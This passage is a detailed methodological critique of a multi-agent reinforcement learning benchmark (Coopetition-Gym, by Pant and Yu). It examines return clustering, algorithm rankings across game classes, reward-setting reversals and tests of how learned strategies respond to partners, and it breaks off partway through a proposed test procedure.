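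The rule keeps plausible but unsupported stories out of a paper. But a high p-value does not show that there is only one cluster, because a test on a small sample may miss a second. Pant and Yu overstate the evidence when they describe such returns as "high-variance unimodal", and "no clear evidence of two clusters" would be accurate.

### The platform game

The rule's most striking application is the platform ecosystem game. After Pant and Yu added three seeds, the returns of MATD3, MADDPG, M3DDPG and LOLA fell by 59% to 93%. The returns appeared to form a low cluster around 2,500 to 3,400 and a high one around 42,000 to 117,000, with nothing in between. They pooled the returns from different reward settings to get 16 per algorithm, and reported these tests:

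| Algorithm | Dip | p-value | Their conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATD3 | 0.142 | 0.0036 | Two clusters |
| MADDPG | 0.139 | 0.0050 | Two clusters |
| M3DDPG | 0.088 | 0.349 | One wide cluster |

They give no result for LOLA. The first two p-values would remain significant after a correction for four tests, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the gap. This does not show that the algorithms have two typical outcomes under the same conditions.

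Pooling returns from different reward settings can create clusters even when each setting has only one. For example, if an algorithm always earns about 100 under one reward and about 300 under another, the pooled returns have two peaks. In this game, counting partners' payoffs could not alone produce the whole gap between clusters, because with five agents and the highest possible weights, the group's integrated return is at most five times its private return for the same behaviour, and the gap is at least twelvefold. Reward settings could still explain the gap if agents learn very different behaviour under each one.

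The reported falls point to another explanation. Let m be the mean of the first seven returns. If the three new returns are not negative, the mean of all ten is at least

(7m + 0 + 0 + 0) / 10 = 0.7m

so adding them can lower the mean by at most 30%. A fall of 93% would require the new returns to average −2.1m, which does not fit the positive values in both clusters. Pant and Yu probably compared the new seeds with the old ones separately. A fall of 93% is then easy to explain, for example if the old runs averaged 42,000 and the new ones 3,000.

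In that case, the two clusters may largely be the old runs and the new runs. The new seeds are again 106 to 108, which had all the M3DDPG failures outside the Apache game. A change in the software, settings or training length between the two batches could explain both the clusters and the failures. The sample size would also fit, since seven old runs under one reward and three new seeds under all three rewards make 16. If this is how Pant and Yu built the sample, every private and cooperative return comes from a new run, and the test can't separate the effect of the batch from that of the reward.

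A quick check is to rerun seed 99, one of the original seeds, with the setup used for the new ones. It gave identical results on two different systems, so if its return now falls in the low cluster, something in the setup has changed. If it reproduces its old return, the researcher should train at least 16 new seeds per reward setting and test each setting separately.

The game that produced these returns is also worth confirming. Pant and Yu describe the platform game here as having two agents with unequal endowments, which would fit partner hold-up. Elsewhere they give it five agents, and Coopetition-Gym's *PlatformEcosystem-v0* models one platform with any number of developers.

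If the clusters persist within one reward setting, the results table should give the number of runs and the mean return for each cluster. A row such as "6 of 16 runs near 3,000, 10 of 16 near 42,000" is more informative than the overall mean of 27,375, which no run came close to. The researcher should then compare contributions, trust and episode length between the clusters to find out what the agents in the low-return cluster learned to do.

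## Ranking algorithms across the four classes of game

With the diverged runs set aside, Pant and Yu compare the best independent learner in each class with the best algorithm that uses centralised training. All of these algorithms learned from the integrated reward. The comparison uses mean returns, which may be sums of payoffs or of rewards, and expresses the difference as

gap = (independent return − centralised return) / centralised return

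A positive gap means that the independent learner leads. ISAC is the best independent learner in all four classes:

| Class | Best centralised | Its return | ISAC's return | Published gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | QMIX | 69,630 | 65,551 | −4.8% | −6.7% to −2.8% |
| Trust | COMA | 60,792 | 65,368 | +7.7% | +2.8% to +13.1% |
| Collective action | MASAC | 1,138,192 | 1,272,467 | +11.8% | +6.6% to +19.4% |
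| Reciprocity | COMA | 125,819 | 122,208 | −2.9% | −6.8% to +1.5% |

Centralised training leads in the interdependence games, and independent learning leads in the trust and collective action games. Neither clearly leads in the reciprocity games, because the interval for the gap between them includes zero. Its width implies a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points with roughly ten seeds. If the true gap is 2.9%, a study would need about 42 seeds per game to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

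The published gaps don't all follow from the published returns. Pant and Yu also give a longer table with the mean return of every algorithm. Its caption describes the same seeds, but its numbers differ:

| Class | Published gap | Recomputed from the returns above | Recomputed from the longer table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | −4.8% | −5.9% | −4.5% against QMIX, −6.1% against COMA |
| Trust | +7.7% | +7.5% | +11.8% |
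| Collective action | +11.8% | +11.8% | +6.6% |
| Reciprocity | −2.9% | −2.9% | −3.1% |

The two tables have the same leader in each class, but the lead differs by four or five points in the trust and collective action games. Most of the difference in collective action comes from MASAC, whose mean is 5% higher in the longer table. The two tables may exclude different diverged runs.

Another passage of the paper assigns the classes differently, with independent learners matching or beating centralised ones in the trust and reciprocity games, and centralised training having the advantage in interdependence and collective action. Both tables contradict this for collective action, and neither shows ISAC ahead in reciprocity. The numbers support the assignment in the first table above.

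### Where the other algorithms stand

The longer table gives these mean returns, in thousands:

| Algorithm | Type | Interdependence | Trust | Collective action | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC | Independent | 65.4 | 65.5 | 1,272.3 | 122.3 |
| COMA | Centralised | 69.6 | 58.6 | 804.4 | 126.1 |
| QMIX | Centralised | 68.4 | 57.2 | 607.8 | 118.4 |
| VDN | Centralised | 63.9 | 49.2 | 666.6 | 106.5 |
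| MASAC | Centralised | 39.7 | 54.8 | 1,193.7 | 85.6 |
| FCP | Independent | 46.3 | 40.8 | 751.4 | 97.2 |
| MADDPG | Centralised | 47.6 | 44.1 | 152.5 | 93.9 |
| LOLA | Independent | 31.0 | 41.2 | 460.8 | 78.5 |
| MAPPO | Centralised | 37.5 | 29.0 | 89.5 | 62.1 |
| IA2C | Independent | 14.6 | 18.2 | 245.5 | 48.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | Fixed | 33.1 | 44.8 | 610.8 | 110.1 |
| Random | Fixed | 17.6 | 32.4 | 56.8 | 42.7 |

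Pant and Yu write that ISAC is the only algorithm in the top three of every class, but by these figures COMA is as well. Both claims exclude the mean-field algorithm. Its interdependence average is the highest, 10 points above COMA's, but it covers only two games, so it isn't comparable with averages over five.

Tit-for-tat does surprisingly well for a policy that doesn't learn. Of the sixteen learning algorithms, eleven beat it in the interdependence games, six in trust, five in collective action and only four in reciprocity. Two copies of tit-for-tat mostly repeat their opening contribution, so its score is close to that of a constant policy. Most learners in the reciprocity games therefore did worse than if they had picked one reasonable contribution and kept to it.

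Random play ranks near the bottom, but it isn't last in any class. IPPO, self-play PPO and IA2C score below it in interdependence games, and self-play PPO, IA2C and MAPPO do in trust games. IPPO also scores below it in collective action games, and both IPPO and self-play PPO do in reciprocity games.

### Why a learner can score below random play

Successful learning can result in a low score. In the joint project, for example, two keepers earn less than two random agents. The same could happen in the public goods game, where the listed equilibrium is to contribute nothing.

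This explanation fits few of the other games. Under the published payoff formula for two players with endowments of 100, an agent earns 100 per step if it keeps everything, but 141 if it contributes 19, even when its partner contributes nothing. Even a selfish agent therefore does better by contributing something, and the integrated reward adds further reasons to contribute. In the trust dilemma, mutual defection also ends the game early.

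Comparison with the reference policies supports the same conclusion. In the collective action games, IPPO averages 38,490, less than half of the 78,840 earned by the policy meant to play the free-riding equilibrium. Pant and Yu interpret a score below this reference as a failure to find even the non-cooperative equilibrium. The reference policy may use too little effort in team production, but correcting that would raise its payoff and widen the gap.

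Poor configuration is a more likely explanation. Unless the code rescales actions, untrained PPO and A2C agents contribute almost nothing. Stable-Baselines3's *Reinforcement Learning Tips and Tricks* warns that leaving actions unscaled can harm learning and be difficult to debug. Soft actor-critic avoids the problem by rescaling its output to the permitted range, as does DDPG, according to Raffin's *Getting Started with Gym and RL in Practice* (2022). Stable-Baselines3 also advises tuning the settings for each new problem and normalising the inputs of PPO and A2C, whereas Pant and Yu kept default settings where possible.

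The ranking fits this explanation fairly well. ISAC and MASAC are soft actor-critic methods, and COMA, QMIX and VDN choose from a list of discrete actions, so none of the top five in the table has to start at zero and learn to move up. The PPO variants are at the bottom. IA2C is a partial exception, because it earns more than four times as much as random play in collective action. The code might rescale actions before they reach the game, in which case the ranking has a different cause.

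A researcher can separate bad configuration from learned defection by plotting contributions during training. An agent that learns to defect starts with substantial contributions and reduces them, while a badly scaled agent starts near zero and stays there. The researcher can also replace one trained agent with a policy that always contributes 19% of its endowment. If the reward in that agent's seat rises, the original agents were not in equilibrium.

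### A class average that is mostly one game

ISAC's five average returns in the collective action games add up to 6,362,336. The Apache game accounts for 5,539,736 of this, or 87%. A 1% change in the Apache return moves the class average as much as a 61% change in the team production return.

The average could therefore rank the wrong algorithm first for most games in the class. MASAC's returns in the first table total 5,690,960. If MASAC earned 20% more than ISAC in each of the four smaller games and 15% less in the Apache game, its total would be the same, and the published gap would still be 11.8% in ISAC's favour.

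This probably did not happen, because Pant and Yu report that four of the five collective action games favour independent learning. All five interdependence games favour centralised training, and results in the other two classes are more mixed. These counts are reassuring, but five games is a small sample. If each game were equally likely to favour either side, all five would favour the same side 6% of the time, and at least four would do so 38% of the time. The published intervals understate this uncertainty because they cover only variation between seeds in the same games.

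Missing results distort the average even more. MADDPG diverged in every Apache run under the integrated reward, so its average of 152,480 should cover only the other four games. ISAC averages 205,650 in those games, which would put MADDPG 26% behind, not 88% behind as the class averages imply. But MADDPG's published standard deviation is almost twice its mean, which is hard to get from four games with returns of this size. Its average may include an Apache return, and users should check the data for one before ranking MADDPG.

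Differences in scale also explain why Cohen's d is below 0.2 in every class, a level that usually counts as negligible. Because its standard deviation mixes games with seeds, d reflects neither the size nor the certainty of the gaps:

| Class | Published gap | Interval excludes zero? | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | −4.8% | Yes | 0.10 |
| Trust | +7.7% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Collective action | +11.8% | Yes | 0.06 |
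| Reciprocity | −2.9% | No | 0.20 |

The d values in the table combine returns from the first table with standard deviations from the longer one. d is smallest in the class with the largest gap and largest in the only unresolved class. The reciprocity value is high because the standard deviations in that class are only about 15% of the mean, compared with 51% to 179% for ISAC in the other classes. Such low variation is odd for games that range from 66 to 200 steps and from two to six players, so Pant and Yu may have calculated these standard deviations differently. Either way, d is a poor guide here to whether an algorithm's lead would matter or persist with new seeds. A researcher should calculate it separately for each game, using only the variation between runs.

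### Normalised scores, ranks and votes

Agarwal and colleagues warn that a few outlier tasks can dominate a mean. The usual remedy is to rescale the returns in each game before averaging them:

normalised score = (R − R_random) / (R_best − R_random)

R is the algorithm's return, and R_best is the highest return of any algorithm in the comparison. Random play scores 0 and the best algorithm scores 1. For Atari games, researchers typically assign the score of 1 to an average human instead.

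Averaging each algorithm's rank over the games discards the size of the differences in returns, so a game with huge returns counts no more than any other. Voting methods treat each game as a ballot that ranks the algorithms by their returns. The Borda count gives an algorithm one point for every rival it beats in each game, which produces the same order as average ranks. A pairwise vote compares every two algorithms by the number of games each wins against the other.

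Applied to the four class averages from the longer table, without the mean-field algorithm, these methods give the following results:

| Algorithm | Plain mean (thousands) | Mean normalised score | Average rank | Pairwise votes won / tied / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISAC | 381 | 0.97 | 1.75 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| COMA | 265 | 0.85 | 1.75 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| QMIX | 213 | 0.77 | 3.5 | 3 / 0 / 2 |
| VDN | 222 | 0.67 | 4.5 | 1 / 1 / 3 |
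| MASAC | 343 | 0.64 | 5.75 | 0 / 2 / 3 |
| FCP | 234 | 0.51 | 6.5 | 0 / 1 / 4 |

The ranks cover fifteen learning algorithms, while the votes cover only the six in the table. MASAC comes second and QMIX last by the plain mean, but every other method puts QMIX third and MASAC fifth, because MASAC's high place in the plain mean depends on the collective action games. ISAC has the highest normalised score but ties with COMA on average rank and in their pairwise vote, where each wins two of the four classes.

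The tie between ISAC and COMA shows a weakness of average ranks, because removing another algorithm from the study could break it. Without QMIX, ISAC would move from third to second in the interdependence games, and its average rank would improve to 1.5, ahead of COMA. Without MASAC, COMA's average rank would improve to 1.5, ahead of ISAC. Neither change would affect how ISAC and COMA play. A pairwise vote avoids this problem, but it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Both methods also treat a lead of 0.1% the same as a lead of 50%.

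Ordinary votes also ignore uncertainty between runs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting the probability of improvement, which is a useful compromise. It is the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other in the same game, averaged over the games. In the earlier example with seven runs per algorithm and a difference of 7 points between the means, the better algorithm wins 39 of the 49 pairings, or about 80%.

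Normalised scores keep the size of differences, but they depend on the chosen reference points and weights. Jordan and colleagues warn that either choice can favour one algorithm. They test a method that looks for the least favourable weights through a game in which one player picks algorithms and the other picks weights to minimise the result. With the normalised scores used here, the second player puts 82% of the weight on the interdependence games and 18% on collective action, and ISAC and COMA then tie at 0.93. ISAC therefore leads under most reasonable weightings of these two classes, but not when interdependence gets almost all the weight. These weights would be hard to defend as the basis for a main score, because they do not reflect which games matter.

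All the figures in the comparison start from class averages, so the Apache game still dominates the collective action column. The remedies work fully only when applied to each of the twenty games separately. *Benchmark Results*, the project's results page, describes rankings and analyses of individual games as forthcoming (Pant and Yu, 2026), but the released data are supposed to include a summary file with a return for each algorithm and game. The best main ranking would use normalised scores per game, with each game weighted equally within its class, and the probability of improvement would be a good check on it.

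### Picking the best of each family

Pant and Yu chose each side's best algorithm after seeing the returns, which tends to inflate the winners' averages. They calculated the published intervals as if they had chosen the pair in advance.

This bias is negligible for ISAC, because the second-best independent learner is 20% to 41% behind it in every class. The centralised algorithms are closer. In the interdependence games, QMIX and COMA are less than 2% apart, and which one is ahead differs between the two tables. Judging by the width of the interval, if they were equally good, picking the higher average would inflate the centralised return by about 0.4%, which is too little to explain the 4.8% gap. In the reciprocity games, correcting for the bias would move the gap closer to zero.

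A larger problem is that the result concerns ISAC more than independent learning. Comparing the median member of each family gives a different picture:

| Class | Median independent learner | Median centralised learner | Centralised lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | 30,938 | 47,879 | 55% |
| Trust | 40,778 | 47,372 | 16% |
| Collective action | 245,515 | 380,132 | 55% |
| Reciprocity | 75,890 | 94,135 | 24% |

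By median, the centralised family leads in every class, so the split between classes disappears. The medians have their own bias, because three of the seven independent learners are the PPO and A2C variants that may be badly configured. Without those three and MAPPO, the centralised lead shrinks to 25% in interdependence, 0.3% in collective action and 7% in reciprocity, but grows to 20% in trust.

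Comparing families by their best member suits someone who can try all sixteen algorithms and keep the winner, while comparing them by their median is more relevant to someone who has to choose a family first. Neither comparison isolates the effect of centralised training, since the families also differ in how their members explore and represent actions.

### Do changing trust and loyalty favour independent learners?

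Pant and Yu suggest that centralised training works best when the relationship between agents is stable. In the trust and collective action games, the agents' own actions change their trust and loyalty, so a centralised critic has to estimate values that keep shifting during training, and it pulls each agent towards those estimates. An independent learner avoids this problem because it learns only from its own reward.

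This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit the classes neatly. Team production belongs to the collective action class but has no loyalty bonus, and the partner hold-up game ends early if trust collapses, even though it belongs to the interdependence class. In the reciprocity games, centralised training has the higher average. Pant and Yu treat the state in those games as a record of past actions, but trust also responds to the agents' behaviour there, just as it does in the trust games.

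The explanation is also too flexible. In the passage that assigns the classes differently, Pant and Yu argue that centralised training disrupts the reciprocal cooperation that independent learners discover gradually. That would explain a lead for independent learners in trust and reciprocity. When each pattern across the four classes gets its own explanation, a good fit after the fact is weak evidence.

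A fairer test compares algorithms that differ mainly in their critics. ISAC and MASAC are both soft actor-critic methods, one independent and one centralised. If changing trust and loyalty hurt centralised critics, ISAC's lead over MASAC should be largest in the trust and collective action games. The longer table shows the opposite:

| Class | Prediction for ISAC's lead | ISAC's lead over MASAC |
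|---|---|---|
| Interdependence | Smaller | 65% |
| Reciprocity | Smaller | 43% |
| Trust | Larger | 20% |
| Collective action | Larger | 7% |

With the returns from the first table, the lead in collective action is 12%, which is still the smallest. The two algorithms may differ in other parts of their code, but a constant difference would be unlikely to shrink the lead where the explanation predicts it should grow. The PPO results do not support the explanation either. It predicts that centralised training should help least in collective action, but MAPPO, the centralised version of PPO, earns 2.3 times as much as IPPO there, compared with 2.8 times in interdependence and 2.0 times in reciprocity.

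The split between the classes more likely reflects which centralised algorithm happens to do well in each. COMA and QMIX do well in interdependence and reciprocity but fall far behind ISAC in collective action, where the Apache game determines the average. Discrete actions could explain part of this pattern.

A direct experiment would train soft actor-critic on two versions of a single game, such as the trust dilemma, one with trust fixed at 0.5 and one where it changes as usual. Each version would be run with a critic that receives only the agent's own observations and actions, and with a centralised critic that receives every agent's. If the explanation is right, the centralised critic should perform worse relative to the other only when trust changes. Testing this means comparing the gap between the critics across the two versions, so each of the four combinations needs twice as many runs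 as each algorithm in a simple comparison. Detecting an effect of one standard deviation would take 32 runs per combination, or 128 in total, compared with 32 in total for a simple comparison.

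## Testing whether the ranking survives a change of reward

The rankings above come from agents trained on the integrated reward. An algorithm that ranks first under that reward could rank lower when agents are rewarded only for their own payoffs. To test this, a researcher has to retrain the algorithms under each reward, because rescoring the existing policies would still measure behaviour that the integrated reward produced.

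### The procedure

The test has five steps:

1. Train every algorithm under the private, integrated and cooperative rewards, with the same rules, observations, training length and algorithm settings.
2. Score all the final policies by the group's total payoff.
3. Calculate the gap between the leading algorithms under each reward, with an interval for how much the gap changes.
4. Compare the full rankings, not only the leaders.
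5. Repeat the training under one unchanged reward with new seeds, to see how much the ranking moves by chance.

The second step needs care because Coopetition-Gym's standard evaluation function sums whatever rewards the game returns to the agents. If the researcher evaluates each policy in the setting it was trained in, the integrated scores may include partners' weighted payoffs while the private scores don't. Evaluating every policy in the private setting avoids this, provided the setting changes only the rewards.

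Switching to the private setting might change more than the reward. Pant and Yu label this setting "Dᵢⱼ = 0", and each agent observes its own row of the weights D by default. If the software sets the weights to zero instead of leaving them out of the reward, the agents' observations also change, and the reciprocity term, which is proportional to D, disappears. Printing the first observation in both settings would show whether the weights are still there.

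For the third step, a bootstrap can resample the runs of every algorithm under every reward, pick each family's best algorithm again in each resample, and recalculate the change in the gap. Picking again accounts for the fact that a family's best algorithm may change with the reward. Algorithms that diverge under some rewards but not others, such as MADDPG in the Apache game, need the same treatment in every ranking. Otherwise, leaving them out of one ranking moves the algorithms ranked below them up a place.

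### A better learner can score lower

A reversal doesn't always mean that the new leader is better at learning from the new reward. Suppose that algorithm A learns faster than algorithm B in the joint project, where each firm has 10 units per round. The returns below are each firm's payoffs in self-play:

| Training reward | A's contribution | A's return | B's contribution | B's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
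| Private | 0 | 1,000 | 3 | 1,150 |
| Cooperative | 10 | 1,500 | 7 | 1,350 |

B leads under the private reward only because it hasn't finished learning to keep its money. A researcher can detect this by freezing one agent and retraining the other. If a B agent stops contributing, it gains 0.25 for each unit it withholds, or 75 over an episode, whereas an A agent has nothing to gain.

### The App Store game

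Pant and Yu's main example of a reversal is the game with Apple, a major developer and a small developer. They compare the best independent learner with the best centralised algorithm:

| Training reward | Independent learner's lead |
|---|---|
| Private | +8.1% |
| Integrated | −1.7% |
| Cooperative | −3.5% |

These are averages over seven seeds, and Pant and Yu report that the pattern holds with ten. In their summary, however, they reverse the finding, putting centralised training ahead under the private reward and independent learners ahead in some games under the integrated one. The detailed table and the chart agree with each other, so the mistake is probably in the summary.

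None of the three gaps has an interval. A rough one can be derived from the published interval for the reciprocity class under the integrated reward, which implies a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points for five games with ten seeds. If the App Store game is typical of its class, one game with seven seeds has a standard error of

2.1 · √5 · √(10/7) ≈ 5.6 points

The lead of 8.1% is then about 1.4 standard errors from zero, and both deficits are well under one standard error from zero. If the private results are equally noisy, the swing of 9.8 points from private to integrated has a standard error of about 7.9 points. A study would then need about 36 seeds per algorithm and reward for an 80% chance of detecting a swing of that size. The game may be less noisy than this, and the released data could show whether it is.

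The choice of score could also produce part of the swing. The integrated reward counts some players' payoffs more than others', so it can change the leader even if nobody's behaviour changes, as in the Samsung–Sony example. Comparing the private and cooperative rewards avoids this problem as long as neither includes extra terms, because both then sum over the agents to the group's total payoff. The swing between these two rewards is 11.6 points, or about 1.5 times the estimated standard error.

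### Eleven new leaders in twenty games

Pant and Yu also claim that the leading family changes in 11 of the 20 games when the reward changes from private to integrated, and that in 9 of those 11 it changes in the same direction as in the App Store game. They refer to an appendix for the individual games, but it contains only a command that generates the table.

The count of 11 is weak evidence by itself. If the two families were tied in every game, each leader would be a coin toss, so the leader would change in about 10 of 20 games. At least 11 changes would occur 41% of the time.

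The shared direction is more informative. If both directions were equally likely, at least 9 of 11 changes would go in one particular direction with a probability of

(55 + 11 + 1) / 2,048 = 3.3%

This figure is valid only if the direction was chosen before anyone saw the results. If a result in either direction would have counted, the probability doubles to 6.5%. Without the App Store game, which the direction came from, the probability of at least 8 of 10 is 5.5%.

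The games also aren't independent trials, because the same algorithms play all of them. If ISAC is the best independent learner in most games, one peculiarity of ISAC could change the leader in many games in the same direction. At most one of the nine changes can come from the collective action class, since independent learners lead four of its five games under the integrated reward, so at least eight come from the other three classes.

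The families are probably not tied in every game, which lowers the number of changes to expect by chance. If one family has the same true lead under both rewards, the expected number depends on how large that lead is compared with its standard error:

| True lead, in standard errors | Leader changes expected in 20 games |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.9 |

Eleven changes of leader would be unremarkable in the first row but strong evidence of a reward effect in the last, and only a control can show which row applies. The researcher would retrain the three best algorithms of each family under the private reward with seven new seeds, which takes 840 runs, and count the games in which the leader differs between the old and new runs. If it differs in about ten games, the original 11 changes are no evidence that the reward matters, but if it differs in two or three, the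 reward is the likely cause of those changes.

For a fair comparison, the integrated runs should use the new seeds too. Runs with the same seed can share starting weights, which could make the rankings under two rewards look more alike than independent runs would. The existing seeds 106 to 108 are a poor substitute for new ones because something besides the seed seems to have changed in those runs.

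### A new leader need not mean a new ranking

Counting leaders ignores everyone below first place. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, compares the order of every pair of algorithms in two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. Suppose four algorithms rank A, B, C, D under the private reward and B, A, C, D under the integrated reward. One of the six pairs changes order, so τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. If the second ranking is A, D, C, B instead, A still ranks first, but three pairs change order and τ is 0. With sixteen algorithms, swapping the top two lowers τ only to 0.98.

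Four algorithms are too few for a convincing result, because two random rankings of four have a τ of at least 0.67 in 17% of cases. With sixteen algorithms, a τ above about 0.36 would be unlikely by chance. But to find out whether the reward matters, a researcher should compare τ with its value in the control, since noise between runs also lowers it. If the rankings from two batches of seeds under the same reward have a τ of 0.90, and the private and integrated rankings have a τ of 0.88, the change of reward has had little effect on the ranking.

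Pant and Yu report no rank correlations, but their figures suggest that at least the bottom of the ranking is stable. In the interdependence games, IPPO averages 13,489 under the integrated reward. No algorithm had a higher return under the private reward than under the integrated reward in any of these games, so IPPO's private average should be no higher than that. ISAC averages 65,364 under the integrated reward. If it lost 53%, which is near the top of the usual range for the algorithms' median losses, it would still have about 31,000 and stay above IPPO. A reversal between ISAC and COMA would therefore leave much of the ranking intact.

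### One algorithm under five rewards

Guo and colleagues provide better evidence that the reward affects what agents achieve, though they varied it for only one algorithm, IPPO. They trained it in the nine SocialJax games under individual rewards, a common reward and three mixtures. The ratio in the table is the weight an agent gives another agent's reward relative to its own. In the seven-player game Clean Up, a ratio of 0.5 means each agent keeps a quarter of its reward and gives an eighth to each of the others.

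The entries are mean returns, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Game | Individual | Ratio 0.25 | Ratio 0.5 | Ratio 0.75 | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 ± 5 | 93 ± 1 | 162 ± 0 | 163 ± 0 | 164 ± 0 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 ± 0 | 70 ± 1 | 283 ± 42 | 393 ± 21 | 420 ± 35 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 ± 1 | 191 ± 18 | 311 ± 30 | 323 ± 18 | 338 ± 29 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 ± 0 | 136 ± 27 | 292 ± 17 | 328 ± 14 | 342 ± 17 |
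| Clean Up | 0 ± 0 | 1,260 ± 87 | 1,780 ± 340 | 1,310 ± 410 | 970 ± 90 |
| Coop Mining | 446 ± 49 | 727 ± 9 | 741 ± 7 | 729 ± 17 | 726 ± 9 |
| Mushrooms | 232 ± 5 | 342 ± 65 | 415 ± 11 | 410 ± 11 | 398 ± 1 |
| Gift Refinement | 105 ± 0 | 184 ± 27 | 299 ± 25 | 342 ± 65 | 505 ± 18 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 ± 40 | 233 ± 48 | 260 ± 23 | 226 ± 12 | 227 ± 17 |

Individual rewards gave the lowest return in every game. The common reward gave the highest return in five games, and a ratio of 0.5 did in the other four. The contrast is greatest between Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents clean a river, and Gift Refinement, where a token triples when an agent gives it away. Moving from a ratio of 0.5 to the common reward nearly halved the return in Clean Up but raised it by 69% in Gift Refinement.

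Guo and colleagues attribute the drop in Clean Up to two problems with a common reward. An agent can't easily tell which of its actions raised a reward that depends on everyone (the credit assignment problem), and it can benefit from others' work while doing nothing (the lazy agent problem). They suggest that the temptation to free-ride in Gift Refinement is so strong that agents need the full common reward.

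The large differences are probably real, but the small ones are uncertain because Guo and colleagues give standard deviations without the number of runs. They also looked for the smallest ratio that achieves 95% of the best return. By this rule, Harvest: Open needs a common reward because a return of 393 misses the 399 threshold. That gap is far smaller than either standard deviation.

Each algorithm should be tested with every reward, because otherwise a comparison can change both at once. In one of the paper's comparisons, VDN beat IPPO trained on individual rewards in six of the nine games. But VDN learns a value for the whole team, so we can't tell whether the algorithm or the reward helped.

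The amount of concern for others that a game seems to require depends on how the researcher builds it into the reward. Guo and colleagues also tested social value orientation, which penalises an agent when the ratio of its partners' average reward to its own differs from a target, expressed as an angle from 0° (individualistic) to 90° (altruistic). In Clean Up, agents with a target of 45° (equal rewards) had a return of only 51, while those with a target of 90° reached 1,411. Under reward exchange, a ratio of 0.25 was enough for a return of 1,260.

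### How much sharing removes the dilemma

For simple games, a researcher can calculate how much sharing is needed for cooperation. In the joint project, contributing becomes worthwhile once a firm values its partner's payoff more than a third as much as its own. If each firm keeps a share s of its payoff and gives the rest to its partner, this happens when s is below 0.75. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) calls this limit the self-interest level and shows that multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change it. Any effect of reward size on behaviour therefore comes from how an algorithm learns, not from the incentives.

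*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) estimates the limit for games that are too complex to solve analytically. Agents first learn from their own rewards, which often leads to poor results for the group. They then exchange increasing shares of their rewards until they switch from selfish policies to collective ones.

This method differs from training new agents under each reward because its agents must first unlearn selfish behaviour. An algorithm that has stopped exploring might need more sharing than the incentives alone require. Applying the method to several algorithms in the same game would show which needs the least sharing to become cooperative. That would be more informative than comparing them at three fixed reward settings.

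### What could cause a reversal

A reversal that persists with more seeds could still have several causes. Pant and Yu attribute the reversal to the partners' payoffs in the reward. They argue against reward size or variance as the cause because, they say, either would shift the gap steadily across the three settings. But the App Store gap does shift steadily, from 8.1% to −1.7% to −3.5%. A better argument against size is that the cooperative reward has the most negative gap, even though it is an average and so no larger overall than the private reward.

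The incentives may also change less than they seem to. In the basic two-player game with synergy, each player earns 148.0 at the equilibrium, and only 7.4 of this comes from the synergy term. The other 95% of a partner's payoff doesn't depend on the agent's contribution in that step, so adding the partner's payoff to the reward mostly adds an amount the agent can't immediately influence.

This makes credit assignment a plausible explanation, though it is unlikely to be the whole one. Only a centralised critic can attribute the added variation to the partner, so independent learners should do relatively worse under the integrated and cooperative rewards, as they do in the App Store game. But credit assignment should be hardest with many agents, and independent learners lead most of the collective action games under the integrated reward, even with four to six agents.

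Two additional rewards would help separate the causes. One is the private reward multiplied by a constant. The other adds the partner's payoff without its share of the synergy, D · (eⱼ − aⱼ + f(aⱼ)), which is the part the agent can't influence in the same step.

| Training reward | Size | Variation from partners' choices | Incentive within a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | Smaller | Low | Own payoff |
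| Private, multiplied by a constant | Larger | Low relative to size | Own payoff |
| Private, plus the part the agent can't influence | Larger | High | Own payoff |
| Integrated | Larger | High | Own and partner's payoff |

Each row mainly changes one feature of the row above it. If the leader changes between the first two rows, reward size matters. A change between the second and third rows points to credit assignment, and a change between the last two points to incentives. These effects aren't perfectly separated, because an agent can still influence what its partner contributes in later steps. With two algorithms and 36 seeds, the four rewards take 288 runs. Repeating the private reward with new seeds to control for noise adds 72.

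## Testing how learned strategies treat their partners

These rankings use returns from self-play, whichever reward the agents learn from, so they don't show whether the agents would punish a partner that stops contributing or exploit one that never punishes.

Two agents can score the same in self-play but differently against another partner. In each round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players who both cooperate get 3 each, and two who both defect get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that always cooperates earns 30 against a copy of itself, and so does one that plays tit-for-tat. Against a partner that always defects, the cooperator earns 0, while tit-for-tat earns 9, getting 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine. The defector earns 50 against the cooperator but only 14 against tit-for-tat.

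### A partner that lapses and returns

A constant defector reveals whether an agent protects itself, but not whether it forgives. For that, a researcher can freeze the learned policy, so that it can respond but no longer learn, and pair it with a scripted partner that defects briefly and then cooperates again. Suppose the partner defects only in rounds 4 and 5. Grim trigger, in the last row, cooperates until its partner defects and then defects forever:

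| Policy under test | Rounds in which it defects | Its total | Partner's total | Partner's gain from lapsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | None | 24 | 34 | +4 |
| Tit-for-tat | 5 and 6 | 27 | 27 | −3 |
| Grim trigger | 5 to 10 | 35 | 15 | −15 |

All three policies earn 30 in self-play. Grim trigger has the highest total in this test only because it keeps defecting against a partner that has gone back to cooperating, so the total is a poor summary. The partner's gain and the number of rounds until cooperation resumes are more useful measures.

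Whether a player punishes a lapse can also depend on how long the lapse lasts. For example, a player might tolerate one defection but retaliate forever after two. A one-round lapse earns its partner 2 extra points, the same as against an unconditional cooperator, but a two-round lapse leaves the partner 11 points worse off. A researcher who tried only one-round lapses would wrongly conclude that this player never punishes.

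In Coopetition-Gym, where contributions are continuous, the test could run as follows:

1. The scripted partner contributes at the level that the policy's own training partner settled on, for 20 steps.
2. It cuts its contribution to a tenth of that level for 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps, then restores it.
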